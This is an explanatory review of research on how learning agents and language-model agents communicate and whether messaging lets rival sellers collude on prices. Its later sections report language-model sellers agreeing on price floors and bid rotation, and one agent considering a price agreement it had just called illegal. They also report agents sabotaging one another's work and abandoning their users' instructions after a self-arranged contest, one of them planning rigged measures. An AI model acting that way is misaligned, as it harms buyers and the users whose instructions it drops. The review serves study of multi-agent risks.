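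A developer who adds these biases leaves the goal and the meaning of the messages open, but strongly influences whether the agents use the channel at all. It is uncertain whether the biases would affect rivals in the same way. Eccles and colleagues tested only agents with a shared reward, and warn that in a mixed-motive game both biases could hurt the agent that has them. An agent whose messages depend on what it knows gives information away, and one that reacts to messages is easier to mislead.

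### Negotiators with nothing to say

Most research on emergent communication has looked at agents on the same side, according to *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field. An early and influential exception is *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), in which two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent has its own private values for the items, so one may care mainly about cherries and the other about peppers. They take turns either proposing a division or accepting the other's last proposal. If they run out of turns without agreeing, both get nothing. The number of turns varies from game to game, because if the last turn were known, one agent could wait until then to make a lopsided offer that the other would have to accept.

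The agents could communicate through up to two channels. One showed each agent the other's proposals, which were binding. The other carried strings of arbitrary symbols, which were not binding and could be false. If the proposal channel was closed, an agent had to decide whether to accept an offer it couldn't see. In some pairs, each agent pursued its own reward, while in others both pursued their combined reward. The table shows the combined reward as a share of the most the pair could have earned.

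| | No channel | Symbols only | Proposals and symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that pursue their own reward | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| Agents that pursue the joint reward | 95% | 99% | 92% |

The self-interested agents gained nothing from the symbols. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol regardless of the items on offer, and their hidden proposals usually claimed the whole pool. When they could see each other's proposals, the same kind of agents bargained quite sensibly. Both opened with high demands and then lowered them. The first agent ended up 24 percentage points below the value of its opening proposal and the second 18 points below, and their shares were roughly equal.

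Agents that pursued the joint reward did use the symbols. One described its values, and the other worked out a division. Cao and colleagues trained a separate program to guess the agents' private values from the messages and the item pool. It was right 81% of the time for the agent that described its values, compared with 20% for a blind guess. For the self-interested agents, it was right 21% and 25% of the time. Talking raised the joint-reward agents' score only from 95% to 99%, because they already did well in silence. Their score fell when they could also see proposals, which Cao and colleagues attributed to training difficulties.

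Both kinds of agent had the same networks and the same channel, so the self-interested pairs must have stayed silent partly because of their interests, not just because codes are hard to learn. One possible reason is that telling a rival you want the cherries lets the rival demand more in return for them. Another is that the agents had no memory of earlier games, so they could mislead a partner without later consequences. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated games would give agents more reason to send reliable messages.

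Giving agents a joint goal would not easily solve the problem. Cao and colleagues also trained a self-interested agent in a community that included joint-reward agents, then tested it against them. When they negotiated through symbols alone, the self-interested agent earned between 97% and 100% of its maximum possible reward. A firm whose agent aimed to raise a rival's profit as well as its own could be exploited in the same way.

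Self-interested agents also made poor use of messages in social dilemmas, mixed-motive games that usually play out over many steps. In 2019 Natasha Jaques and colleagues studied five such agents in a simulated two-dimensional world. Ordinary training gave weak results, which improved when agents received an extra reward for messages that changed what the others did. Eccles and colleagues tried a similar reward in their two cooperative tasks and saw no significant gain. They suggest that a sender can influence a receiver with messages unrelated to what the sender has seen.

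### How much conflict communication survives

By 2021, most results for agents with conflicting interests were negative. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) asked whether this was true of conflict in general or only of the amount of conflict in earlier experiments. In their game, a sender and a receiver each have a target on a circle. Only the sender has information about where the targets are, and the receiver chooses a point on the circle. Each agent wants that point to be close to its own target. The angle between the targets measures the conflict. At 0° the agents want the same thing, and at 180° any gain for one is a loss for the other.

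Standard training produced communication between agents with partly conflicting interests. The messages carried less information as the angle grew, and at 120° they carried almost none.

The geometry helps to explain this. A receiver that knows nothing lands 90° from each target on average, while one that knows where both targets are goes to its own, which leaves the sender as far from its target as the two targets are from each other. When the targets are 30° apart, the sender is much better off telling the truth, because it ends up 30° from its target instead of 90°. When they are 120° apart, the truth would leave it 120° away, so silence is better. In that case, a point halfway between the targets would leave both agents 60° away, which is better for both than silence, but nothing makes the receiver stop there.

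Noukhovitch and colleagues distinguish communication from manipulation, in which the sender gains at the receiver's expense. That distinction is more useful here than the one between truth and lies, because a symbol whose only meaning comes from how the agents use it can hardly be a lie in the ordinary sense. We can still ask whether the receiver does better by reading the messages than by ignoring them.

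Noukhovitch and colleagues also returned to the negotiation game. They could not reproduce the earlier result for the symbol channel, and one of the agents learned to hide its proposals. After a slight change to the rules, self-interested agents did learn to communicate. The researchers conclude that communication emerges only if both agents benefit from it. *The Signaler-Responder Game* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for a much simpler game, which has only eight combinations of strategies and payoffs that can all be calculated exactly. Signalling emerged in that game only if the signaller gained from sending the signal and the responder gained from acting on it.

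### What a biased sender can credibly say

In the circle game, players communicate less as their interests conflict more, but no complete theory describes how much information rational players would exchange. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out such a theory in 1982 for a similar game on a straight line.

Suppose demand can be any number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and only the sender knows it. The receiver chooses how much to order and wants the order to equal demand. The sender wants the order to exceed demand by a fixed amount b, which economists call its bias. Each loses the square of the distance from what it wants:

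receiver's loss = (order − demand)²

sender's loss = (order − demand − b)²

Let b be 0.1. The sender can't credibly report exact numbers. If the receiver believed such reports, a sender that saw 0.5 would report 0.6. The receiver would learn to subtract 0.1, the sender would then report 0.7, and so on.

Two vague words can work, however. Say the sender reports "low" when demand is below some number c and "high" when it is above. The receiver's best response is to order the middle of the range, which is c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high". The sender will respect the dividing line only if, when demand is exactly c, it likes the two orders equally. Its ideal order, c + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between them:

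c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

This gives c = 0.3. The receiver orders 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If demand is 0.2, the sender would like an order of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so it says "low". If demand is 0.35, it would like 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it says "high". The sender never gains by using the wrong word, even though nothing forces it to use the right one.

A third word would not fit. By the same reasoning, each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.4. Even if the first range had no length, three ranges would need 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the line is only 1 long. With a bias of 0.25 or more, not even two words fit, and the sender can't tell the receiver anything.

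Using two words reduces the receiver's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031, or by 63%, and reduces the sender's average loss by the same amount. But the players won't necessarily use them. At any bias there is also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's messages are meaningless, the receiver ignores them, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

Cao and colleagues thought their negotiators' silence fit Crawford and Sobel's theory, which predicts no communication once interests diverge by a certain amount (0.25 in Crawford and Sobel's example). It isn't clear where the negotiation game would fall on such a scale, so the negotiators' silence does not imply that agents with a milder conflict would be silent too.

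### What learners do with a biased sender

Condorelli and Furlan ran this game with two learners that started with no knowledge. The game had 21 levels of demand, 21 symbols with no preset meaning and 41 possible orders. Both agents followed the update rule from the stock-ordering game for up to ten million rounds and experimented less over time. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 51 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5.

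The learners did not get stuck in babbling. At almost every bias, their messages carried about as much information as in the most informative equilibrium, and at middling levels of bias they carried more. This excess partly reflects incomplete learning. At a bias of 0.2, for example, the receiver could have improved its result by about 10% by responding better to what the sender was doing. When the learners had more time to experiment, they came closer to the equilibrium.

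The agents also developed a shared code without fixed partners. When Condorelli and Furlan randomly matched ten senders with ten receivers in every round, all ten senders learned to use the symbols the same way, and the receivers understood them in nearly the same way. Learning took longer than with fixed partners, but the agents eventually did just as well. Random matching is closer to a market, where an agent may deal with several others whose histories it doesn't share.

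In one variation, where low demand was more likely than high demand, the receiver lost more than it would have by ignoring every message and always placing the same order. The sender apparently manipulated the receiver, which should not happen in equilibrium because a receiver can always ignore the messages. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation.

These learners were much simpler than Cao's negotiators, yet they communicated and the negotiators did not, probably because the games differ. Better information helps both sides equally on average in the demand game, as the two-word example shows, but in a negotiation it can help one side by hurting the other.

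In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied a version in which only the sender learns. The sender is a Q-learner, and the receiver always knows the sender's current habits and responds to them as well as possible. The setup is meant to resemble a rental platform that suggests prices to its hosts. Because the receiver is so simple, the researchers can prove what the sender will learn as well as simulate it.

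If the sender and receiver have the same goal, babbling can't last. Suppose the sender starts by choosing symbols at random, so the receiver always orders 0.5. By chance, the sender then uses one symbol slightly more often when demand is 0.9, and the receiver learns to order slightly more after that symbol. A larger order is better when demand is high and worse when it is low, so the sender learns to use the symbol more when demand is high and less when it is low. The receiver then responds to it more strongly. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen proved that with 21 levels of demand, any language the sender settles on delivers at least 98% of the possible benefit from communication. Their simulations from a random start ended between 98.0% and 99.5%.

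The sender never quite reached 100% in these simulations, even if it began with a perfect code, because it has to experiment in order to learn. If one message in ten is random, a receiver that reads the symbol for 0.9 has to allow for the chance that the message is random, and orders about 0.86. The symbol for 0.85 leads to an order of about 0.815. When demand is 0.85, the sender therefore gets a better order by sending the symbol for 0.9. It learns to exaggerate, the receiver becomes more cautious, and the symbols for the highest levels of demand gradually merge, as do those for the lowest.

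Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen proved that unless the sender's bias is tiny, none of the equilibria is stable for this learner, so the sender's language never settles. In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used the same symbols for all the highest levels of demand. Below that, it had a different symbol for almost every level, but the symbols kept changing meaning. At each level, the sender learned to use a higher level's symbol to get a larger order, and the receiver then took that symbol to mean lower demand. Eventually the symbol for the lowest level fell out of use, so when it did appear, the receiver treated it as an accident and ordered a middling amount. The sender then began using it for middling levels of demand, and the cycle started again.

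Grade inflation works similarly. Teachers keep giving higher grades, but employers can still learn something from a grade as long as they know the current standard. Despite the constant exaggeration, both the sender and the receiver did better on average than in the best of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. So a sender in this game can be persistently dishonest, always trying to make demand look higher than it is, and still keep the receiver well informed.

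That result depends on a receiver that keeps up with every change. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen suspect that a slower receiver would get less information and that communication might even collapse into babbling. How quickly the developer sets the sender to cut back its experimentation also matters. If it cuts back very slowly, the sender nearly always finds a perfect code when interests are aligned, but with a bias, slower reductions eventually leave it worse off.

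### Reporting a fact and keeping a promise

The senders in these last two studies, and Condorelli and Furlan's receivers, are simple programs with a small table of estimates. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen accept that their findings may therefore not apply elsewhere, but defend their choice by arguing that more sophisticated methods build on the same kind of learning. The circle game offers some support, since Noukhovitch and colleagues used neural networks and also found communication when interests partly conflicted.

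Condorelli and Furlan suggest that explicit collusion between sophisticated algorithms may be as worrying as tacit collusion. Their experiment supports only part of that claim, by showing that learners with different interests can develop a code, one of the things a cartel of reinforcement learners would need. But the sender in their game reports a fact that it cannot change. A seller that promises to hold the cartel price is describing its own next move, and it can still undercut its rival after the rival has believed the promise.

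Some messages that help cartels are closer to reports of fact, such as the sales reports in Awaya and Krishna's argument. Learners that can develop a code for demand might develop one for sales too. They would also have to learn to start a price war when the reports don't match, and to accept lower profits while it lasts.

Nothing in the demand game would teach them that. Each round stands alone, so neither side can punish the other later for what it did. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen conjecture that a patient receiver could change this by deliberately responding badly to messages it dislikes until the sender stopped sending them. That would work only if the sender gave some weight to future rewards, and in their main model it gives them none.

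## What happens when reinforcement learners in competition are given a channel?

The Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues had no channel, but they did give weight to future profit, and they learned to punish price cuts. The researchers tested the punishment by forcing one seller in each of 1,000 trained pairs to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other seller dropped its price to about 1.54, not far above the competitive price of 1.47. In most cases the punishment ended after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time and reduced the price-cutting seller's total profit by 3 to 4% on average.

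The high prices depended on this punishment. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ from 0.95 to 0.35, so that later losses counted for little, the average collusion index fell from 0.85 to 0.16. Sellers that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish anyone, also earned little more than the competitive profit.

A channel could still have helped these learners. The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. With two, both sellers settled on the same constant price in only about 28% of sessions, and at mid-range settings pairs took 850,000 periods to settle, which is over 2,300 years if prices change once a day. By contrast, most of Fonseca and Normann's groups of students agreed on the best possible price in the first period they could talk.

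### Deep learners without messages

A channel can increase cooperation more if sellers compete without one, and deep reinforcement learners often seem to. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compared Q-learners with two common kinds of deep learner. A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates the value of each price and trains on randomly drawn past experiences. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, directly adjusts the probability of choosing each price, in small steps. Each learner competed against another of the same kind in three simulated markets, with 20 runs per combination. The table shows the approximate collusion index, measured in profits.

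| Market | Q-learners | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers prefer cheaper sellers, but some buy from dearer ones | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All customers buy from the cheapest seller | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| As above, but each seller has limited capacity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

Deng and colleagues suggest that a Q-learner can lock on to a run of high prices because it updates after every period, whereas a DQN learns from random samples of its memory, which break up such runs. They did not test this explanation. The deep learners also had only 100,000 periods to learn, compared with a million for the Q-learners.

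A further test casts doubt on whether the Q-learners in this study kept prices high by punishing price cuts. Deng and colleagues stopped a trained Q-learner from learning and put a new deep learner in the market with it. The newcomer learned to charge about 1.6 while the Q-learner stayed at about 1.8 or slightly below, and the newcomer earned more than a cartel member would. The market was a copy of the one in which Calvano and colleagues saw sellers punish price cuts, but this Q-learner apparently did not punish the newcomer for undercutting it. According to *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024), some researchers think that Q-learners often reach high prices because they explore too little and get stuck at those prices early.

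*By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) also found high prices among deep learners, in markets of three or five DQN or PPO sellers without messages. Average prices rose above even the cartel price of 1.50. The researchers put the competitive price at 1.01, but that is right only for the version of the market in which everyone buys from the cheapest seller. In another version, customers favour cheaper sellers only mildly. By the paper's own profit formula, if all three sellers in that version charge 1.60, none can earn more by changing its price alone, so high prices there are not a sign of collusion.

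Prices also ended above the competitive level in the cheapest-seller version, though the sellers earned less. Hiding the rivals' prices made little difference. That is hard to explain if sellers kept prices high by punishing price cuts, although a seller could still notice a rival's cut through its own lost sales. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), deep learners reached collusive prices faster than Q-learners, but only in some runs.

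Deep learners therefore don't reliably collude without communicating, so a channel could in principle make a large difference. It is less clear that they would learn to use one, since a seller that has always competed has never experienced the loss that a threatened price war would bring.

### Rock-paper-scissors with an informant

Schwalbe's suggestion that algorithms might need to communicate to collude led to an early experiment, though it was not about prices. In *Winning at Any Cost*, Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2021) had three DQNs play rock-paper-scissors against one another, with these rewards.

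| Outcome | Rewards |
|---|---|
| One player beats the other two | 2 for the winner, −1 for each loser |
| Two players beat the third | 0.5 for each winner, −1 for the loser |
| All moves are the same, or all are different | 0 for everyone |

Before training began, the researchers chose two of the agents as partners. In every game, one partner picked its move first, and the program passed that move to the second partner before the second partner chose its own. The second partner received the move as one extra number alongside 8,100 other inputs, and nothing indicated that the number was another player's next move. Each agent was still trying to maximise its own reward.

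The agents trained in 30 runs, ten at each of three learning rates, and each run had 100 episodes of 300 games. After about five episodes, the partners began to earn more on average. For roughly the next 30 episodes, the third agent rarely beat both of them at once. By about episode 45, the partners' advantage had disappeared and all three agents were averaging about zero.

Schlechtinger and colleagues write that different training settings could have prolonged the advantage, but they preferred a return to zero. They compare this to a market in which two firms can cut prices to squeeze out a third only until the cuts hurt the two firms themselves. In 15 further runs, they replaced the third agent with a player that moved at random. The partners gained less early on but did slightly better later, so the third agent's learning may account for part of the decline.

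The researchers expected the partners to learn to choose different moves, because the third agent can then never beat both. But the receiver can avoid the sender's move in two ways, with opposite results for the sender. These are the average rewards per game if the third agent moves at random.

| The receiver's response | Receiver | Sender | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the move that beats the sender's | +0.83 | −0.67 | −0.17 |
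| Copy the sender's move | −0.17 | −0.17 | +0.33 |
| Choose the move that loses to the sender's | −0.67 | +0.83 | −0.17 |

A receiver that cares only about its own reward should therefore beat the sender, with four fifths of its gain taken from that supposed partner. A self-interested sender with any choice would stop sending its move or send a false one. Here the sender had no choice and, in the terms that Noukhovitch and colleagues used, the channel could work only because the sender was unable to close it.

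### The same result without messages

In a second condition, Schlechtinger and colleagues removed the message and changed the partners' rewards. Each partner earned 1 whenever the third agent lost or tied and −1 whenever it won. The partners again gained an advantage after about five episodes. It was clearest between episodes 20 and 40 and then disappeared.

Schlechtinger's *Investigating, Predicting, and Mitigating Collusive Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Pricing AIs* (2024) gives the third agent's win rate for each block of 20 episodes. In both conditions, it was zero in the first two blocks and 10% in the other three. In a few of the runs with changed rewards, the partners never lost their advantage. One partner repeated a single move from episode 22 onwards, and the other kept playing the move that loses to it, which they could do without exchanging messages.

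Schlechtinger and colleagues concluded that agents can learn to cooperate without being explicitly trained to. In the message condition, however, the researchers fixed nearly all of the four things a designer may leave open. They supplied the channel, chose who would use it, and made the sender report its move truthfully in every game. That also fixed what each number stood for, although the receiver had to discover this for itself. The experiment therefore shows that a DQN can learn to exploit accurate information about another player's next move. In the condition with changed rewards, the researchers supplied the goal of working against the third agent, so the cooperation there was hardly unprogrammed either.

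In the ordinary runs, which had neither messages nor changed rewards, one agent pulled ahead after about five episodes thanks to a lucky choice of moves. From about episode 40, all three agents averaged zero, often while repeating recognisable patterns of moves. The researchers also called this collusion among all three.

The rewards in every game add up to zero, so the three agents have no joint profit to increase and no customers to take it from. Three players who choose independently at random also average zero each, which is the competitive outcome of this game. An average of zero is therefore not evidence of collusion.

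The patterns are weak evidence too. Schlechtinger's thesis describes agents that did not exploit another agent's predictable moves, and interprets this as giving up a quick win to protect their long-term reward. But the agents may just not have learned how to win. Schlechtinger and colleagues did not calculate the agents' best responses to each other. Calvano and colleagues did this for their Q-learners, and could rule out a similar explanation for many of them because the learned strategies came close to each seller's best response to its rival.

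### An algorithm with ready-made phrases

The clearest evidence that messages help a learning algorithm cooperate comes from an experiment in *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018), in which the algorithm didn't have to invent or interpret a code. The paper first compared 25 algorithms in a wide range of repeated two-player games. Only one, called S++, was among the best on all six measures, whether the games lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds.

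Before play begins, S++ uses the rules of the game to work out 13 possible strategies, whereas a Q-learner builds its strategy from nothing. Five each offer the partner a different compromise and punish it for departing from the offer. Another five make the same offers without the punishment. The rest include a cautious strategy that guarantees a minimum payoff and a simple reinforcement learner. S++ keeps a running estimate of how much it can expect to earn per round, considers only the strategies that might earn that much, and follows one of them for several rounds before reconsidering.

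A punishment continues until the partner has earned less in total than it would have by accepting the offer. In the two-seller market from the first section, that would take two days of competitive prices.

S++ cooperated well with copies of itself but not with people. In a first study without messages, people and S++ cooperated with each other in fewer than 30% of rounds, and people did not cooperate consistently with one another either. Crandall and colleagues then created S#, a version of the algorithm that could send messages from a fixed list at the start of each round. The list had 19 messages, according to the 2017 preprint *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues).

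Each strategy came with rules for which messages to send and when. A strategy with punishment opens by proposing a plan and threatening to punish the partner for breaking it. If the partner goes along, S# sends praise. If the partner breaks the plan and profits from it, S# announces the punishment, sends messages expressing pleasure during it, then sends a message of forgiveness and proposes the plan again. A similar approach worked among Cooper and Kühn's students, whose explicit threats prevented more cheating than their promises did.

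If its partner proposes a plan that might give S# a high enough payoff, S# limits itself to strategies that fit the plan. It gives less weight to proposals from a partner that often breaks them, and it stops sending messages to a partner that keeps ignoring S#'s proposals. These rules limit how much a dishonest partner can gain from cheap talk.

### What talking added

Crandall and colleagues tested the algorithm in three studies, with 220 participants and 472 repeated games in total. In the last study, 66 people played three games, one of them a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the sellers' dilemma. They did not know whether their partner was a person or a program. Only some pairs could send messages.

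Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Pairs of S# without messages cooperated about as often as pairs of people with messages. When S# pairs could exchange messages, they cooperated far more consistently than any pair that included a person. Messages also helped partners reach steady cooperation sooner.

S# sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, while people sent more praise. Participants still rated S# about as highly as human partners for intelligence, clear intentions and useful communication. Hiding the partner's identity may have helped. According to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, studies have consistently found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people.

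People did worse than copies of S# because many abandoned cooperation after establishing it, which almost always lowered their own payoff, and a sizeable share broke their promises. S# usually did what it proposed, because it based its messages on the strategy it was about to follow. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people could have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S# if they had been as loyal and honest.

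This gets around Aumann's objection that a rival's message may reveal nothing about its plans. S# usually proposes plans it is set to follow, so a partner has good reason to believe its proposals. But this link between messages and plans is a design choice, and an algorithm trained only for profit would lack it unless training happened to produce it.

S# learned very little of its communication. Crandall and colleagues chose the phrases, tied them to strategies, and decided when the algorithm should threaten, forgive or stay silent. They also built in a search for compromises between the players, and their stated aim was an algorithm that cooperates. During play, S# learned which strategy to follow with a particular partner.

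However, nobody programmed S# for a specific game. It worked out the possible compromises from the rules it was given, even in games its designers had not anticipated. Suppose two rival firms each bought such an algorithm to set prices. Neither would have to ask for a cartel, since high prices for both would be one of the compromises the algorithm was built to find, propose and enforce. The firms would also be running copies of the same program, the pairing that cooperated best. The developer would have programmed cooperation in general, and the cartel would result from applying it to a market.

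### Pricing and messages together

None of these experiments tests the whole question. The Q-learners set prices but had no channel, the rock-paper-scissors players had a channel but no market, and S# used phrases that people had written for it. Pricing experiments in which reinforcement learners develop their own messages are hard to find, and no published study seems to show such learners using their messages to form a cartel.

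The closest study is *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), which trained a language model to set prices by rewarding it in the market. During development, the researchers tried many configurations with and without a message channel and never saw tacit collusion. They did not plan these trials as a comparison or run the full collusion test on all of them, so the trials are weak evidence about the channel's effect. In a controlled experiment with the same kind of agent, none of the 48 points tested was collusive. A Q-learner did meet the same test for collusion in the same market, so collusion was possible there.

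The researchers attribute the failure to how the agent represents its situation. A Q-learner keeps a separate table entry for each situation, so it can learn one response to a rival's price cut and another to its own, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for every situation. In a simplified version of the problem, every agent with shared weights cut its price whenever it had just seen a high one, and fell 50 to 56% short of the best possible result. A version with separate entries cut its price only 1% of the time and fell 1.2% short.

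The part of the network that chose the price apparently had no usable signal for when the rival had cut its price and the agent had not. An agent like that can't direct its punishment at cheating. Even if its rival clearly proposed holding the cartel price, neither seller could enforce it.

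## What do language-model agents do when rivals can write to each other?

The sellers in that study learned from market rewards how to set prices. Large general-purpose models can understand a proposal without such training, and they can explain what a cartel is, what a price war is and why firms try to avoid price wars. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that, in a simulated business, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, the agent considered proposing a price agreement to a rival.

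In the experiments below, researchers also gave such models a way to write to each other. The agents were working only for their own profit, and still had to decide whether to use the channel to cooperate with rivals.

### Two sellers, with and without messages

Han, Wu and Xiao (2023), in *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for hundreds of rounds. Each seller paid 2 for every unit, and its sales followed a simple formula:

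units sold = 1,400 − 200 × own price + 100 × rival's price

This makes the competitive price 6 and the cartel price 8. The agents did not know the formula. Each round they saw the last 20 rounds of prices, sales and profits, and every 20 rounds they reviewed their strategy. In one version they chose their prices without communicating, and in the other they could first talk to each other about anything.

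The silent sellers tried prices across the range from 6 to 8 and settled at about 7. The talking sellers were discussing prices within the first 20 rounds, and after 1,000 rounds they were charging almost 8. They needed fewer than 50 rounds to keep their prices steadily between the competitive and cartel levels, while the silent sellers needed more than 300.

Han and colleagues compared prices, but their formula also shows what each price was worth to the sellers.

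| Price that both sellers charge | Profit per seller each round | Extra profit from the best undercut |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3,200 | 0 |
| 7 | 3,500 | 113 |
| 8 | 3,600 | 450 |

At a price of 7, the silent sellers were halfway to the cartel price but were already making three quarters of the extra profit a cartel could bring. Moving up to the cartel price of 8 would add just 100 to each seller's profit while quadrupling what either could gain by undercutting the other, which makes the move risky for a seller that doesn't know what its rival will do.

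The agents often used messages to discuss a price change before making it, and Han and colleagues think this built trust and made a price war less likely. It may also explain why prices fluctuated more with messages than without, which the researchers found counterintuitive. A seller that explains a price change first may be less likely to alarm its rival, so it can keep experimenting.

The researchers also saved the game in which sellers could message each other after round 400 and continued it in two copies, one with messages and one without. Without messages, prices immediately fluctuated less and soon stopped changing. With messages, they kept rising slowly towards 8. The paper's appendix lists only one run with messages throughout and one with the ban on messages, so chance could account for some of the difference.

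*Shall We Team Up* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which shares all three of the earlier paper's authors, ran each version five times. Silent sellers again settled on prices of about 7. Sellers that could talk made explicit agreements within the first 30 rounds and ended up near 8. At first they agreed only on rough ranges. In round 20 of one run, for example, one seller suggested that "we can both maximize our profit by exploring different price points", and the other agreed. Later they named exact prices, and their prices then fluctuated less.

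When Wu and colleagues banned talk after round 400, prices settled between 7 and 8, much as they had among the silent sellers. The researchers conclude that communication caused the rise to the cartel price, which is fair only for the last part of the rise, because GPT-4 sellers could reach 7 without messages. Talk mattered much more for Fonseca and Normann's groups of four students, whose prices stayed low until they could chat.

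Being able to talk was not enough by itself to make the agents cooperate. When Wu and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5, prices moved erratically even though the agents could still communicate. Gemini Pro and Claude 2 performed about as badly.

Wu and colleagues call cooperation spontaneous only if the agents discover its benefits during the game rather than learning them in training. They argue that GPT-4 passed this test because prices rose gradually, whereas an agent with prior knowledge would have aimed for the cartel price from the start. This isn't very convincing, because an agent can know what a cartel is and still need many rounds to find the most profitable price in a market it has never seen.

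Kushal Agrawal and colleagues studied a different kind of market in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), with several language-model sellers trading against buyers. The sellers colluded more when they could message one another. How much they colluded also depended on the model, whether someone oversaw them, and whether their superiors pressed them for results.

### Thirteen models in an auction

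*Shall We Team Up* tested pricing with a single version of GPT-4. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 13 models in another simulated auction. Three buyers and three sellers submitted sealed bids and asking prices over eight rounds, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint between its bid and asking price. The agents could also message one another.

Every model's agents tried to coordinate at least sometimes. Some proposed a minimum asking price, while others took turns. A seller running on Grok 4 wrote, "Let's rotate who gets the high bid." A seller running on Claude Sonnet 4 congratulated the others on pushing prices from 66 to 83.

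OpenAI's o3, one of the 13 models tested, also read the records and scored the agents' conduct from 0 to 10 for illegality. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, and was 51% for o3 itself.

These scores are a rough guide at best. They mostly reflect what agents wrote, and the results include no auctions without messages for comparing prices. The judge also applied a broad definition of collusion. In some games, sellers could write only to buyers. A seller running on Claude Opus 4 told a buyer, "I'll ask 40, you bid 64, clearing at 52", and o3 gave it a 9. In most markets that would be an ordinary negotiated sale. Here it let the pair get around the sealed bidding, which may have hurt other traders, but it was not a cartel of sellers. Some of the highest scores in the main results are also partly due to deals like this, so the percentages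 probably overstate how often sellers fixed prices against buyers.

### From price floors to defection

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simpler market with three to eight sellers. All paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By the third round, the sellers had explicitly agreed on price floors.

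That is fast for a group of up to eight. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, language-model sellers that did not communicate struggled to reach stable prices even in a group of five.

However, Anthropic's account omits the prompts, the number of runs, how long the sellers kept to the price floors they agreed on, and how much they earned. It is also unclear how much the channel added, since the sellers matched one another's prices even after Anthropic removed it.

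In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, but communication did not keep cooperation going. The agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic does not report in which round this happened. If the agents knew when the game would end, they may have defected near the end, when there was little time left for anyone to punish them.

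Anthropic attributes the simultaneous defection to the agents' similarity. Copies of one model that face the same situation tend to make the same choice, even when they have many options. In a software project, for example, 18 of 30 agents gave a code branch the same name. This similarity could help a cartel form, because a price floor that seems sensible to one copy will probably seem sensible to the others. It could also end the cartel if every copy decides to undercut on the same day. Rival firms' agents would usually have different instructions and histories, and often different models, so Anthropic expects their behaviour to vary more.

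The most encouraging cooperation in Anthropic's report came when three copies of a model were each told to convert the same program to a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed, and they soon began sabotaging one another's work. In many runs, though, the agents eventually wrote notes explaining their instructions, apologising and agreeing to stop. The conflict ended in a truce in 98% of 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it ended by force or not at all.

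In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed, without being asked, to hold a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The losers accepted the result, which meant giving up what their users had told them to do. One agent planned to propose measures that looked neutral but would favour its own language. Messages let agents with conflicting goals settle a dispute, although each user might have preferred a different settlement.

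### A channel that sellers seldom used to collude

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which collusion was far from automatic. Three sellers, each with a cost of 10, posted prices for ten rounds, and the cheapest made the sale. With each price, a seller could send the others a short, non-binding message. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over time or stayed at 15 or higher. They tried three sets of instructions, none of which mentioned coordination.

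| Instructions | Collusive runs |
|---|---|
| The rules and the goal of maximising total profit | 1 of 5 |
| The same, with advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| The same again, with a patient, reward-seeking personality | 3 of 5 |

Huang and colleagues suspect that the personality made collusion more likely. This is plausible, since patience makes it easier to resist undercutting. But with only five runs for each set of instructions, a gap as wide as three to none would appear about one time in six even if both sets had the same effect. Oddly, advice to think long-term did not make collusion more likely.

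The experiment can't show whether the messages mattered, because the researchers did not run a version without them. They describe the result as tacit collusion that arose without explicit coordination channels, though their sellers could message each other. A steady rise in price over ten rounds is also weak evidence of an agreement.

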